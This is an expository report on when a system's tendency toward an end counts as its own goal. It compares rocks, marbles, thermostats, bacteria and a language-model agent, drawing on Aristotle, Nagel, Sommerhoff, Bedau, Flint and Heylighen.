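# Degrees of Goal-Directedness: When a Tendency Toward an End Counts as a System's Own Goal

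## The five questions and the systems they are asked about

A system is goal-directed when it pursues an end rather than merely arriving at one. Philosophers have studied goal-directedness since antiquity under the name teleology, from *telos*, Greek for an end or goal. In the twentieth century biologists took it up to describe what organisms do, and artificial intelligence researchers now ask about it because they build systems that carry out long tasks on their own. These groups disagree about which systems are goal-directed, and about whether the property belongs to the systems at all or whether human observers read it into them.

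Most people would say that a falcon diving at a pigeon has a goal and that a rock rolling off a cliff doesn't. Yet each has an *end state*, a state or set of states toward which it tends, and each shows a *tendency*, a pattern in which a system reaches or approaches its end state more often than chance would explain. The rock almost always reaches the ground, while the falcon may miss on most of its dives, so reliability can't explain why only the falcon has a goal. Having a mind is a better explanation, but many writers deny that a goal requires one. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts that the biologist Ernst Mayr gave a bacterium's movement the goal of reaching an area of higher oxygen, and that the philosopher Ernest Nagel treated the body's regulation of water in the blood as a textbook case of goal-directedness. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), is willing to include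 house plants and thermostats, and thinks the water cycle might well qualify.

### Five questions

The difference between the rock and the falcon divides into five questions. They organize criteria that philosophers, biologists and AI researchers use, usually two or three at a time.

How wide is the range of circumstances in which the tendency holds? These circumstances include the system's starting points, its surroundings and disturbances, meaning changes that would stop it reaching its end state if nothing compensated for them. The test is to start the system from many places, interfere with it on the way, and record where the tendency fails. Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness are both relevant to this question. Persistence is getting back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the same end from different starting points or by different paths.

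How determinate is the end? Several descriptions of a system's goal may fit everything it has done so far. The test is to arrange a case in which two of those descriptions predict different behaviour, and see which prediction is correct. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which rise and sink over the course of a day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps, although the benefit of the behaviour is a steady supply of oxygen. (Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like escape from predators.) Without the lamps, "constant light" and "constant oxygen" would describe the plankton's behaviour equally well.

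How often does the system succeed? To measure this, an investigator fixes a range of circumstances in advance, runs many trials within it, and calculates the share that finish in the end state.

How far does the tendency work through the system's own parts? This is called *internal mediation*, and the test for it is to disable or alter something inside the system, leave the outside forces as they were, and see whether the tendency disappears.

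Does the end depend on one route? An observer can test this by blocking the usual path or taking away the usual means and seeing whether the system reaches the end some other way.

These questions aren't fully independent. A success rate is meaningful only for a specified set of circumstances, and a system with several routes to its end will usually cope with more disturbances than a system with one. Some definitions deliberately combine two of the questions. A comment on the forum post *Goal-directedness* defines the property, to a first approximation, as consistently arriving at "a narrow region of state space from a broad range of starting points", which covers both the range of circumstances and the determinacy of the end. The questions are still worth separating because real systems do well on some and badly on others.

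### Five systems

This report uses five examples throughout. The first is a falling rock. The second is a marble in a bowl, which looks more purposeful than the rock because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Nagel added a condition to his definition largely to exclude the marble. The third is a thermostat, which controls a heater to keep a room near a chosen temperature. The fourth is a bacterium that climbs a food gradient, swimming toward higher concentrations of food. The fifth is a language-model agent, a language model run in a loop with tools so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. A user has told this agent to fix a bug in a piece of software.

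The rock will fall from any height and from anywhere near the Earth's surface, so its range of starting points is enormous. The range of disturbances it can overcome is narrow. It may glance off a branch and still reach the ground by a new path, but every path open to it runs downward, so a ledge with a lip a few centimetres high will hold it indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Natural Philosophy* makes the same observation about Aristotle's elements, which push in only one direction, so a roof stays in place and presses down on the walls. The rock's success rate is therefore close to perfect in open air and much lower on a terraced hillside. Internal mediation is close to nil, since a hollowed-out rock or a lump of iron would fall in the same way.

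It is harder to judge how determinate the rock's end is. "The ground", "the lowest point within reach" and "the centre of the Earth" all fit an ordinary fall. The ledge counts against the centre of the Earth, unless the rock is trying to get there and failing, and nothing about the rock indicates whether it is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) adds that an observer could also view a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, which it always achieves.

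The answers are different for the thermostat. In a common design, a strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes, which opens or closes the heater's circuit. With the dial at 20 °C, the device nearly always succeeds within the heater's limits, despite an open window, a cold night or a crowd of guests. Internal mediation is high, because jamming the strip removes the tendency even if the weather stays the same. Route-dependence is also high, which counts against the thermostat. It can warm the room only through the heater, and if someone unplugs that, it won't shut the window instead. For determinacy, placing a lamp next to the strip helps settle what the end is. The lamp keeps the strip at 20 °C, so the heater stays off and the room goes cold. Judged by what the device does, the end is therefore a temperature at the strip, although its makers intended a temperature in the room,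 and by that standard the lamp makes the device fail.

### Ends from within and ends from outside

That last disagreement is about where an end comes from. An *intrinsic* end comes from a system's own organisation, while an *imposed* end comes from a maker, a user or an outside force. The contrast goes back to Aristotle's *Physics* (around 350 BC), which separates things that exist by nature from things made by craft. Animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) each have within them a source of motion and rest. A bed has such a source only through its material, so a dropped bed falls because it is made of wood. Aristotle borrows an example from the earlier thinker Antiphon, who said that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sprouted, the shoot would be wood and not a bed.

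The same reasoning applies to the thermostat. Its strip's tendency to bend when warm is its own, because it comes from the metal, but whoever designed the device and turned the dial made the bending serve to keep a room at 20 °C. This is true even though the controlling part is inside the case. Aristotle allows for this with the example of a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is in the patient, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor. So a system can have plenty of internal mediation without having an intrinsic end.

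Aristotle held that earth moves downward by nature, which groups a falling rock with a growing plant. He qualified this, however. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a heavy body's nature explains why it goes down but isn't what moves it, since otherwise it would be up to the rock when to fall. Modern physics, which explains the fall by gravitational attraction, gives less reason still to call the rock's end its own. Recent writers who keep Aristotle's contrast tend to redraw it around living things. In *A Matter of Time* (2026), the most basic goal is one that an organisation generates for itself, to remain a viable unity, which excludes a machine's assigned target. On this view, a bacterium has an intrinsic end but a rock does not. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) classes AI systems, like beds, as artefacts with ends "imposed from without".

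Aristotle argues that natural things have ends, but he first sets out the opposing case. On that view, vapour rises, cools and falls as rain of necessity, and the corn grows as a result, but the rain doesn't fall for the sake of the corn. Teeth might likewise be sharp in front and broad behind by necessity, with the animals whose parts happened to fit together surviving and the others dying out, as Empedocles had proposed. Aristotle answers that coincidences are rare, whereas teeth come up the same way always or for the most part, and that whatever does not come about by coincidence must come about for an end. The last step is weak, because by his own account frequent rain in winter is no coincidence either, and a regular process with an ordinary physical cause needn't be for anything. Natural selection, which Empedocles' proposal distantly resembles, also explains well-fitted teeth without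 a purpose laid down beforehand. Aristotle's description of natural processes is better than his argument. He writes that each tends toward the same completion "if there is no impediment", which roughly answers the question about circumstances.

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas required very little for something to have an end. He counted anything that acts as an agent, with or without knowledge. In *That every Agent acts to some End*, a chapter of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, he argues that an agent to which all effects were indifferent would have no more reason to produce one than another, and so would produce none. Every agent therefore tends to some definite effect, "and that is called its end". A target is the end of both the archer and the arrow's path. The rock also has an end on this definition. According to an editorial note to the English translation, the claim then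 means only that physical agents "work definitely and uniformly". The definition can't explain what the falcon has that the rock lacks, because it covers everything that behaves regularly.

Still, the chapter does establish that missing an end is different from not having one. Aquinas observes that people fault a physician for failing to heal, but not a builder. A low success rate is a failure only relative to an end that something else has already fixed. Tugby points out that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so function claims must be at least partly about what the knife can do now. An end therefore doesn't have to act backward from the future to count. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas also distinguishes human beings, who move themselves to an end, from things that lack reason, which are directed to an end as an arrow is by an archer. A bacterium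 would belong with the arrow, which is roughly the opposite of where *A Matter of Time* puts it.

### A profile instead of a score

All five answers come in degrees. A system can succeed in more or fewer trials, cope with more or fewer disturbances, and have one route to the end or several. These degrees also depend on which trials are chosen. Suppose the heater can cope with nights down to −10 °C, and the thermostat holds the room at 20 °C on ninety-nine of a hundred nights milder than that. If a hundred nights at −30 °C are added and it fails on all of them, the success rate drops to about half, though the thermostat has not changed.

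The five questions can also rank systems differently. One system is indisputably more goal-directed than another only if it does at least as well on all five questions and better on at least one. Neither the rock nor the thermostat meets this condition, because the thermostat does far better on internal mediation, but the rock needs no power supply and tends downward from almost anywhere. Combining the five answers into a single score requires weighting the questions, and much of the disagreement between rival theories is about those weights. Until that is settled, a system is most accurately described by a profile that lists all five answers separately.

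Some recent work proposes a single scale. Francis Heylighen restricts goal-directedness to systems far from equilibrium, which excludes a ball in a bowl. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of creature-like patterns in a simulated world called Lenia, objects that this also excludes Lenia's patterns, and would place all such systems on one continuum according to how complex their landscape of end states is. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, also describes a continuum, from simple dynamical systems through organisms to language models. They are probably right that there is no sharp break, but a single scale ranks every pair of systems, including pairs like the rock and the thermostat that have no obvious order. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to assess AI agents, treats intentionality, goal complexity,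 goal execution, resilience and adaptation as separate components. Under intentionality it includes a graded scale for purpose, which starts with purely reactive behaviour, followed by systems that can restate a goal but are easily redirected. A single total could hide the fact that an agent executes its tasks well but sits near the bottom of that scale.

Four families of views give the questions different weight. Behavioural views, including Nagel's, are based on a pattern in what the system does, either persistence and plasticity or, in more mathematical versions, convergence on a small set of states. Views about the source of direction focus on what steers the system, which may be something outside it, such as the gradient around a bacterium, or controls within it. A third family requires an internal state that encodes the end and guides behaviour toward it, although *Goal-Directedness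 is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) warns that an agent's goal need not lie entirely in its internals. On interpretive views, a system has a goal when attributing one to it is the best or most useful way to explain and predict what it does.

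## Goal-directedness as persistent and flexible behaviour

A pilot who watches a rocket follow the plane through one evasive turn after another has no doubt that the rocket has a target and that the target is the plane. Morton Beckner (1967) gives this example in an encyclopedia entry titled *Teleology*. The rocket's movement is enough evidence, even though the pilot may know nothing about who built it or what is inside it. Behavioural views turn this evidence into a definition. On these views, a system has a goal when it behaves persistently and flexibly because of its present organisation, and nothing more has to be true about minds, makers or ancestry.

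The definition makes few assumptions and covers very different things. A falcon, a heat-seeking missile and the mechanisms that hold a human body near 37 °C share little material or history, but all show Nagel's two marks, persistence and plasticity. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls goal-directedness a "here-and-now" property. Natural selection or an engineer may explain how a system got its organisation, but a missile assembled by accident would chase aircraft just as a factory-built one does. A designer's intentions don't settle the goal either. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could seek people its designer never meant to harm.

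Investigators can also test for a goal before they understand the mechanism, by moving the target or blocking the path and watching how the system responds. Tugby notes that this order matters because Nagel and others define a part's function by what it contributes to the system's goal. If identifying the goal required knowing the functions first, the definitions would be circular.

### Control by error

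Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave the view its first modern form in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" proposes to study an object only through its input, the outside events that change it, and its output, the changes it makes in its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy and passive if the energy comes from whatever is acting on it, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event.

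Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concede that "may be interpreted" is a loose phrase in their definition of purposeful behaviour, and their examples are clearer. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands aren't heading for any particular final state. A gun can fire at random as easily as at a target. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different, because reaching the target is part of how it works, and they call such machines intrinsically purposeful. They mean less by this than Aristotle would have, since the torpedo steers itself toward a goal that its makers gave it.

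The torpedo steers by negative feedback, turning to reduce its error, which is the difference between its heading and the direction of the target. If it starts 10 degrees off course and each correction halves the error, the error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and so on. If the target moves, the same process reduces the new error. The torpedo responds to its present error, so nothing in the future has to act on it. Rosenblueth and colleagues conclude that teleology in their sense is compatible with determinism. Such control is much older than their theory. *The Things We Do* describes the water clock of Ktesibios, which kept a vessel at a constant level much as a toilet cistern does.

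Feedback doesn't guarantee success. If each correction is 2.2 times the size of the error, successive errors are 10, −12, 14.4 and −17.3, and the torpedo swings wider every time. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that misses in this way, and compare it with a patient with cerebellar damage whose hand shakes more and more as a glass of water nears the mouth. In both cases the error controls the movement, but the movement still fails, which raises the question of how behaviour alone could reveal a goal that a system never reaches.

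"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but it also lists purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. These claims are consistent only if a signal before the strike is enough feedback. The paper's grading of purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it requires has held up better. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

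### Directive correlation

George Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offers a condition on measurable quantities in place of an observer's interpretation. He called it directive correlation. Beckner explains it with a device that automatically tracks a moving target. Let *e* be the bearing of the target and *a* the bearing of the device, so that the end state is *a* = *e*. The two bearings are directively correlated with respect to that end state when three things are true:

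1. They are independent, in that any value of *a* is compatible with any value of *e*.
2. The earlier value of some steering variable (Sommerhoff's word is "coenetic") helps to cause the present values of both. For the tracker this is the target's own earlier position, which partly determines where the target is now and also where the device points.
3. The steering variable acts in such a way that the two resulting values are enough to produce the end state.

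Behaviour counts as purposive when the steering variable is also one of the two correlated variables, as it is here. This requirement excludes some well-matched pairs, such as a tree's leaf fall and the frost. A tree that drops its leaves as the days shorten is ready for the frost, but the season causes both the leaf fall and the frost, and the tree isn't responding to the frost.

Stern's *A Sharper Image* (2020) quotes a later version, from 1969, in which the goal can occur only if some function of the two variables equals zero, *f*(*a*, *e*) = 0. This makes the match necessary for the goal, whereas Beckner's summary makes it sufficient. The difference disappears if the goal is to point at the target, because the match is then the goal itself. But the match is not sufficient for hitting the target, since a perfectly aimed gun may still misfire.

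Sommerhoff also emphasized improbability. A device that pointed at random, in whole degrees, would match the target one time in 360, and would match it at ten unrelated moments less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. He thought the wonder people feel at purposeful behaviour is surprise at results like this. But improbability is not enough to distinguish purposeful behaviour, because, as Stern observes, laws of physics have the same form. A ray of light entering glass bends so that an equation between two angles holds exactly, and nobody thinks the ray is aiming at anything. The distinction must therefore depend mainly on independence. Sommerhoff required the mechanism to bring the match about, and excluded cases in which the match already follows from the axioms that describe the system.

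The same requirement excludes rivers, which a critic might offer as a counterexample. A river looks both persistent and flexible because it keeps moving toward the sea and goes around the hills in its way. Let *e* be the slope of the land at some point and *a* the direction of the water there. The slope determines the direction, so the two variables fail the first condition. The tracker meets that condition because someone could switch it off, jam it or wire it backwards, and it could then point anywhere, regardless of where the target went.

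This comparison is slightly biased against the river, because it compares a river flowing normally with a broken tracker. While the tracker is working, the target determines its bearing about as firmly as the land determines the river's course. Most of the later problems with this family of definitions come from this similarity.

### Plasticity and the water in the blood

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite defined goal-directed activity by "persistence toward the goal under varying conditions", whether or not it involves a conscious intention. Tugby explains that writers like Braithwaite had in mind different environments, not just different starting points, so a falcon that can catch pigeons only over open fields is less plastic than one that can also catch them between tall buildings.

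The definition looks circular because it uses the word "goal". Beckner replies that an investigator can find the goal by successive approximation. The investigator guesses what an animal seems to be persistent about, changes the conditions, and revises the guess if the animal does something unexpected. Beckner also rejects the psychologist E. C. Tolman's further condition that purposive creatures get better with practice, because an animal could in principle be born able to do whatever another has to learn.

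Nagel gives a more exact definition. He starts with the parts of a system whose states affect whether it is in some end state *G*. A *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take the system out of *G* if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is *directively organised* toward *G* if, when a primary variation occurs within a certain range, the other parts change so as to keep the system in *G* or bring it back. The definition also covers changes in the surroundings. The wider the range, the more directively organised the system is.

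His main example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* presents a simplified version in which the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. To use made-up figures, suppose the muscles release 5 units an hour and the kidneys remove 5, so the level is steady. The animal then drinks, and another 3 units an hour start to arrive from the gut. If nothing else changed, the proportion of water would keep rising. But the rise makes the kidneys remove more, say 7 units an hour, and the muscles release less, say 4. The blood now receives 7 units an hour, 3 from the gut and 4 from the muscles, and loses 7, so the level stops rising a little above 90%. Once the gut is empty, the kidneys remove more than the blood receives, and the level falls back. When the animal sweats, the kidneys remove less water and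 the muscles release more, which brings the level back up.

This system is persistent because it corrects each disturbance, and plastic because it can reach the same level from too much water or too little, with its two organs contributing in different proportions. It has this organisation even when nothing disturbs it, since Nagel says the organs would have adjusted if the blood had received more or less water than it did. The description doesn't mention a purpose. On Nagel's account, people who say that the kidneys speed up *in order to* keep the level at 90% are drawing attention to the end of a process, and people who describe the mechanism are drawing attention to the beginning of the same process.

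### The equilibrium problem

The marble in its bowl also fits this definition, since it returns to the bottom from any side. So does a pendulum slowed by friction, which ends up hanging straight down after every gust of wind. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel admitted that persistence and plasticity turn up in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored", and thought that a concept so widely applicable would be superfluous.

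A damped pendulum and a feedback device can obey the same equation of motion. For small swings, the pendulum's angle θ obeys θ″ = −(g/L)θ − cθ′, where θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, θ″ is its acceleration, g is the strength of gravity, L is the pendulum's length and c depends on friction. A motor that turns a gun barrel toward a stationary target with a force proportional to the error θ obeys θ″ = −kθ − cθ′, which is the same equation with k in place of g/L. A record of the movements would therefore not show which of them came from the feedback device.

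Defenders of the view have therefore looked for a further condition on how the system works. Nagel adopted Sommerhoff's idea and required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, or "orthogonal". It isn't clear which variables he meant, and Bedau considers the possibilities in turn.

On the plainest reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an ideal marble or pendulum, but Bedau describes two slightly less ideal pendulums that meet the condition. One hangs from a rubber band, whose length varies with the local temperature. The other hangs from a balloon, so the pull of gravity on it changes as air pressure moves the balloon up and down. Neither the temperature nor the air pressure can be worked out from gravity, so each pendulum has two independent variables, yet neither has a goal. Most real pendulums would also meet the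 condition, since factors like air resistance vary independently.

Two independent *restoring* forces, such as the kidneys and muscles provide for the blood, don't seem to be enough for goal-directedness. Requiring them would exclude the rubber and balloon pendulums, which only gravity brings back. But Bedau can give a pendulum a steel bob and put a magnet underneath it. Gravity and magnetism then independently pull the bob back to its lowest point, yet adding a magnet doesn't seem to give a pendulum a goal.

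Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the blood. The kidneys and the muscles both respond to the concentration of water but not to each other, so they are no better coordinated than gravity and the magnet. Responding to the same concentration could arguably count as a kind of coordination, much like what Sommerhoff's steering variable provides. But then the pendulum would also qualify, because the position of the bob determines both pulls.

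Some of Nagel's remarks suggest that the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones. In a pendulum they aren't, because once a gust has moved the bob, the laws of motion determine how hard gravity pulls it back. But they aren't independent in a healthy animal either. Drinking produces a matching response from the kidneys, and if it didn't, the kidneys wouldn't be regulating the animal's water level.

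After the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised his earlier position, Nagel qualified it to require that disturbance and response be independent *apart from* the balance that the system itself brings about. He illustrates this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that swing outward as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. The engine's speed has no effect on how far the arms spread until someone connects the governor, because the two are tied together by the linkage rather than by a law of nature. Bedau replies that the marble's balance in the bowl also depends on the structure of the system, and not on the laws of nature alone, because the marble no longer comes back after a push if someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides.

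Nagel's revised condition is the best of the five, and Bedau's example of the shattered bowl doesn't quite refute it. When the governor is unhitched, the speed and the spread of the arms both still exist and can take many different pairs of values. When the bowl is shattered, there is no restoring force left to vary. The objection works if Bedau reshapes the bowl instead of breaking it. A steep bowl sends the marble back hard, a shallow one sends it back gently, and an upside-down one sends it further away, like a thermostat wired backwards. The laws of nature allow all of these responses until someone settles the shape of the bowl, just as they allow any spread of the arms until someone attaches the governor.

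Bedau also considers the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's suggestion that in goal-directed behaviour the causal connection between disturbance and response mustn't be simple and direct. As a counterexample, he describes a pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. He also hangs this pendulum from the bob of another. The causal connections are now very indirect, but the device is still only a pendulum and isn't goal-directed.

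### Bedau's missing ingredient

Bedau concludes that the marble lacks value rather than complexity. Its return to the bottom of the bowl needn't be good for anything, whereas a woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the people who use a steam engine benefit from its steady speed. For behaviour to be "good for" something in Bedau's sense, the beneficiary must have interests of its own, whatever a third party may think, and the behaviour must promote or be part of those interests. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath. A continual supply of water keeps the whirlpool going, but a whirlpool can't be better or worse off.

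He supports this by putting the same marble and bowl in different surroundings. An animal might have a marble-like object in a bowl-like cavity as an organ of balance, or a person might put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how stable it is. The marble rolls as before, but because its rolling now benefits the animal or the person, it is part of a goal-directed system. Belonging to something larger and more complex wouldn't be enough, since a solar system can contain simple equilibrium systems without anything in it having a goal. Human interest wouldn't be enough either, since someone might want the marble to reach the bottom without that giving the marble a goal. Nor is human interest necessary, since undiscovered species have goals that nobody takes an interest in.

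These comparisons don't isolate value, though. The animal and the person are already persistent and flexible in Nagel's sense and the solar system is not, so the marble's new status may come from its connection to them rather than from value. A fairer test needs a system that regulates itself and benefits nobody. Suppose a wheeled robot stays upright by reading the position of a marble in a bowl, and keeps doing so in an abandoned warehouse after everyone who had a use for it has died. It would be odd to say that the robot lost its goal when the last of them died. Bedau partly allows for this in a note, granting that a system needn't do any actual good if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would. The robot's builders presumably did. But nobody believed or intended anything about the missile that came together by accident, so Bedau has to deny that it has a goal, however persistently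 it follows the plane.

Beckner's example of a moth raises a different difficulty. A male moth flies toward the scent of a female just as persistently when the scent is on a surface covered with insecticide. Bedau can say that following the scent usually benefits moths, but then the goal of this flight would depend on how other flights turn out, not only on the moth's present organisation.

The value diagnosis explains why making a pendulum more complicated never seems to make it goal-directed. Bedau, however, presents value as necessary but not sufficient. Rain is good for corn, which has interests in his sense if any plant does, yet rain doesn't fall for the sake of the corn. The definition therefore still needs something like Nagel's pattern.

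A defender can also avoid appealing to value by following Rosenblueth and colleagues, who in 1943 counted only active behaviour as purposeful. The marble returns using energy from the push, whereas a steam engine corrects its speed with its own steam. Tugby adds that feedback systems have something like a detector, which pendulums and marbles lack. Bedau asserts in a note that his conclusions carry over to definitions based on feedback, but he doesn't work through those definitions.

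The Sun might be the example he needs. If its core becomes hotter than usual, the core expands, which cools it and slows the nuclear reactions, and if it becomes cooler, it contracts and the reactions speed up. The Sun supplies its own energy and regulates its own output, yet few people would say that it aims at a steady temperature. Requiring a separate sensor would exclude it. That may well be the right condition, but it concerns what is inside a system, so the view would then depend on something the pilot could not see.

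### Giving the marble a small degree of goal-directedness

The other option is to count the marble as goal-directed. Braithwaite and Nagel already held that persistence and plasticity come in degrees, and Tugby wonders why they didn't conclude that the marble is less goal-directed than a homing missile. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have been willing to accept such simple cases by 1950, when they gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock have since developed the idea that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

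Nagel's worry that the concept would apply to nearly everything is much less serious if goal-directedness comes in degrees. Nearly every object has some mass, and it is still useful to know how much. The harder problem is measuring the range of disturbances that a system can overcome. The marble recovers from a push in any direction, at any strength up to the one that sends it over the rim. That is an infinite number of disturbances, and the missile also recovers from infinitely many, so counting them can't distinguish the two systems. Measuring the marble's basin, the set of states from which it rolls back to the bottom, gives a definite answer, but by that measure a wider bowl makes the marble more goal-directed, which is not what the concept is meant to capture.

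Counting *kinds* of disturbance produces a ranking closer to the ordinary one. The marble can recover from pushes but little else, whereas the missile can correct for a turning target, a crosswind and a bad launch angle. But the count depends on how we decide whether two disturbances differ in kind, and someone who wants the missile to rank higher can easily choose a list that gives that result.

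Bedau has another objection to counting the marble as goal-directed, and treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree doesn't answer it. If every persistent and plastic system has a goal, a faulty system has the wrong one. Suppose the metal strip in a thermostat has warped, so that the device holds the room at 26 °C when the dial is set to 20 °C. It still compensates for open windows and cold nights. By Nagel's definition, it is very good at pursuing 26 °C rather than bad at pursuing 20 °C.

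This is acceptable for a thermostat but harder to accept for an animal. The thermostat's owner wanted 20 °C, but the device itself now tends toward 26 °C. If disease led an animal's kidneys and muscles to hold its blood at 85% water, a doctor would say they were failing to keep it at 90%, not that they had a new goal. A defender can reply that the animal as a whole persistently keeps itself alive, and that 90% contributes to this while 85% endangers it. The standard then comes from a larger pattern of behaviour, without any appeal to value. But survival is also Bedau's first example of a plant's interests, so he and the defender may be describing the same fact.

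## Goal-directedness as convergence on a small set of states

Nagel's definition describes a system part by part. When one part changes, the others change to compensate. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems whose states change over time according to a fixed rule, describes the same pattern for the whole system at once. For a marble, the state is its position and velocity, and the rule is the laws of motion. When a system moves toward some set of states from a range of starting points and then stays near it, that set is an *attractor*, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin.

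### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, used these ideas to define an "optimizing system". Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a broader basin, and continues to do so despite disturbances. Flint wanted one definition to cover both a computer solving an optimization problem and a team of people building a house. He imagines the builders in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If someone knocks down a few walls overnight, the builders put them back in the morning and still end up with a house that matches the blueprint.

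Flint's computing example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with the estimate *x* = 1 and repeatedly moves *x* a small step down the slope of (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² = 2. The slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), or −4 at the start, so with a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004. The program settles at about 1.414. If someone overwrites *x* with 3 while it is running, the later steps bring it back down to 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. The basin is smaller than Flint thinks. He takes it to include every number the computer can represent, but from −3 the program settles at −1.414, where the function is also zero, and from 30 each step overshoots by more than the last, like the torpedo that overcorrects.

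Flint's definition excludes some systems that merely settle down or stay put. If someone moves one billiard ball while several are rolling, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite that gets a nudge stays in its new orbit. The AI researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions would absurdly make a bottle cap an optimizer for keeping water in the bottle. Flint's doesn't, because water that starts outside the bottle stays outside, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

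The clause about disturbances adds less than it seems to, because a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, reach the target set. Flint also counts everything in the chamber as part of the system, so even a new barrier only moves the system to another configuration, which is either in the basin or not. On this view, the range of circumstances in which a tendency holds is given by the size and shape of the basin.

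Flint reserves the term "goal-directed agent" for optimizing systems that divide into an agent and a world it acts on, so he doesn't say that every optimizing system has a goal. He calls the degree to which a system divides in this way its duality, one of three dimensions on which he compares optimizing systems. A robot moving a vase has a lot of duality, while a tree has none. The tree grows toward its full size from a seed, or from a stump after someone cuts it down, but no part of it does the optimizing while another part undergoes it.

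The other two dimensions are robustness and retargetability. Robustness depends on how many features of a system can change, and by how much, without altering where the system ends up. A self-driving car still reaches its destination if someone moves it to another street, but perhaps not if someone changes a few critical bits in its computer's memory. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but a barrier will stop it. If the valley also contains a capable robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot will lift the ball over the barrier. Flint puts both systems on one continuous scale, so the marble in its bowl is a weak optimizing system rather than a counterexample.

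Lifting the ball over the barrier means moving it away from the bottom for a while, which gravity can't do when the ball is at rest. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) treats a similar ability, accepting short-term frustration in favour of long-term gains, as part of agency.

A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target set and leave it just as robust. Altering a few memory registers can make a robot carry the vase somewhere else, and flipping one sign could make the robot in the valley push the ball to the highest point. No change that small would make a ball roll to a different place. A tree is an intermediate case, since it would grow leaves of another shape only if the genetic code changed in all of its cells. The thermostat is much more retargetable than the marble, because its dial is easier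 to change than the shape of a bowl. A user can retarget a language-model agent by rewriting one sentence of its instructions. But being easier to retarget doesn't make a system more goal-directed, since a person whom nobody can talk out of an ambition is harder to retarget than a thermostat and yet more goal-directed.

### Heylighen's attractors

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, goes further than Flint and identifies a goal with an attractor, as long as the attractor is far from equilibrium. He argues that this explains the features earlier writers used to define goal-directedness. Equifinality, which means reaching the same result from different starting conditions, follows because all states in a basin lead to the same attractor. Persistence follows because a system still heads for the attractor after a disturbance moves it elsewhere in the basin. Plasticity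 follows because the basin contains many paths to the attractor, and the system can switch from one to another along the way.

In concerted action, several parts work together toward one result. A system's state includes the states of all its parts, so when the system returns to its attractor, the changes in its parts must together have brought it there. The kidneys and muscles that restore the water in the blood act in concert in this sense. But so do gravity and the magnet under Bedau's pendulum, which suggests that the attractor account explains concerted action only in a weak sense.

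The marble has all four features, which is why Heylighen needs the condition about equilibrium. In an entry also titled *Goal-directedness*, for the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, he and Cliff Joslyn say that a goal-directed system has to keep working to maintain a state that wouldn't otherwise last. Rosenblueth and colleagues made much the same distinction with active behaviour.

A system can also be far from equilibrium without being goal-directed. A liquid heated from below can form convection cells, circular flows that last only while the heating does. In *A RESEARCH STORY*, Heylighen's research group at CLEA in Brussels doesn't consider these cells effectively goal-directed, because a small reduction in the temperature difference may destroy them. The group says a goal-directed system must act to maintain itself and succeed despite disturbances. In its simulations of chemical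 reaction networks, self-maintaining networks became more resilient when they ended up in larger basins, though the group doesn't know how large a basin has to be.

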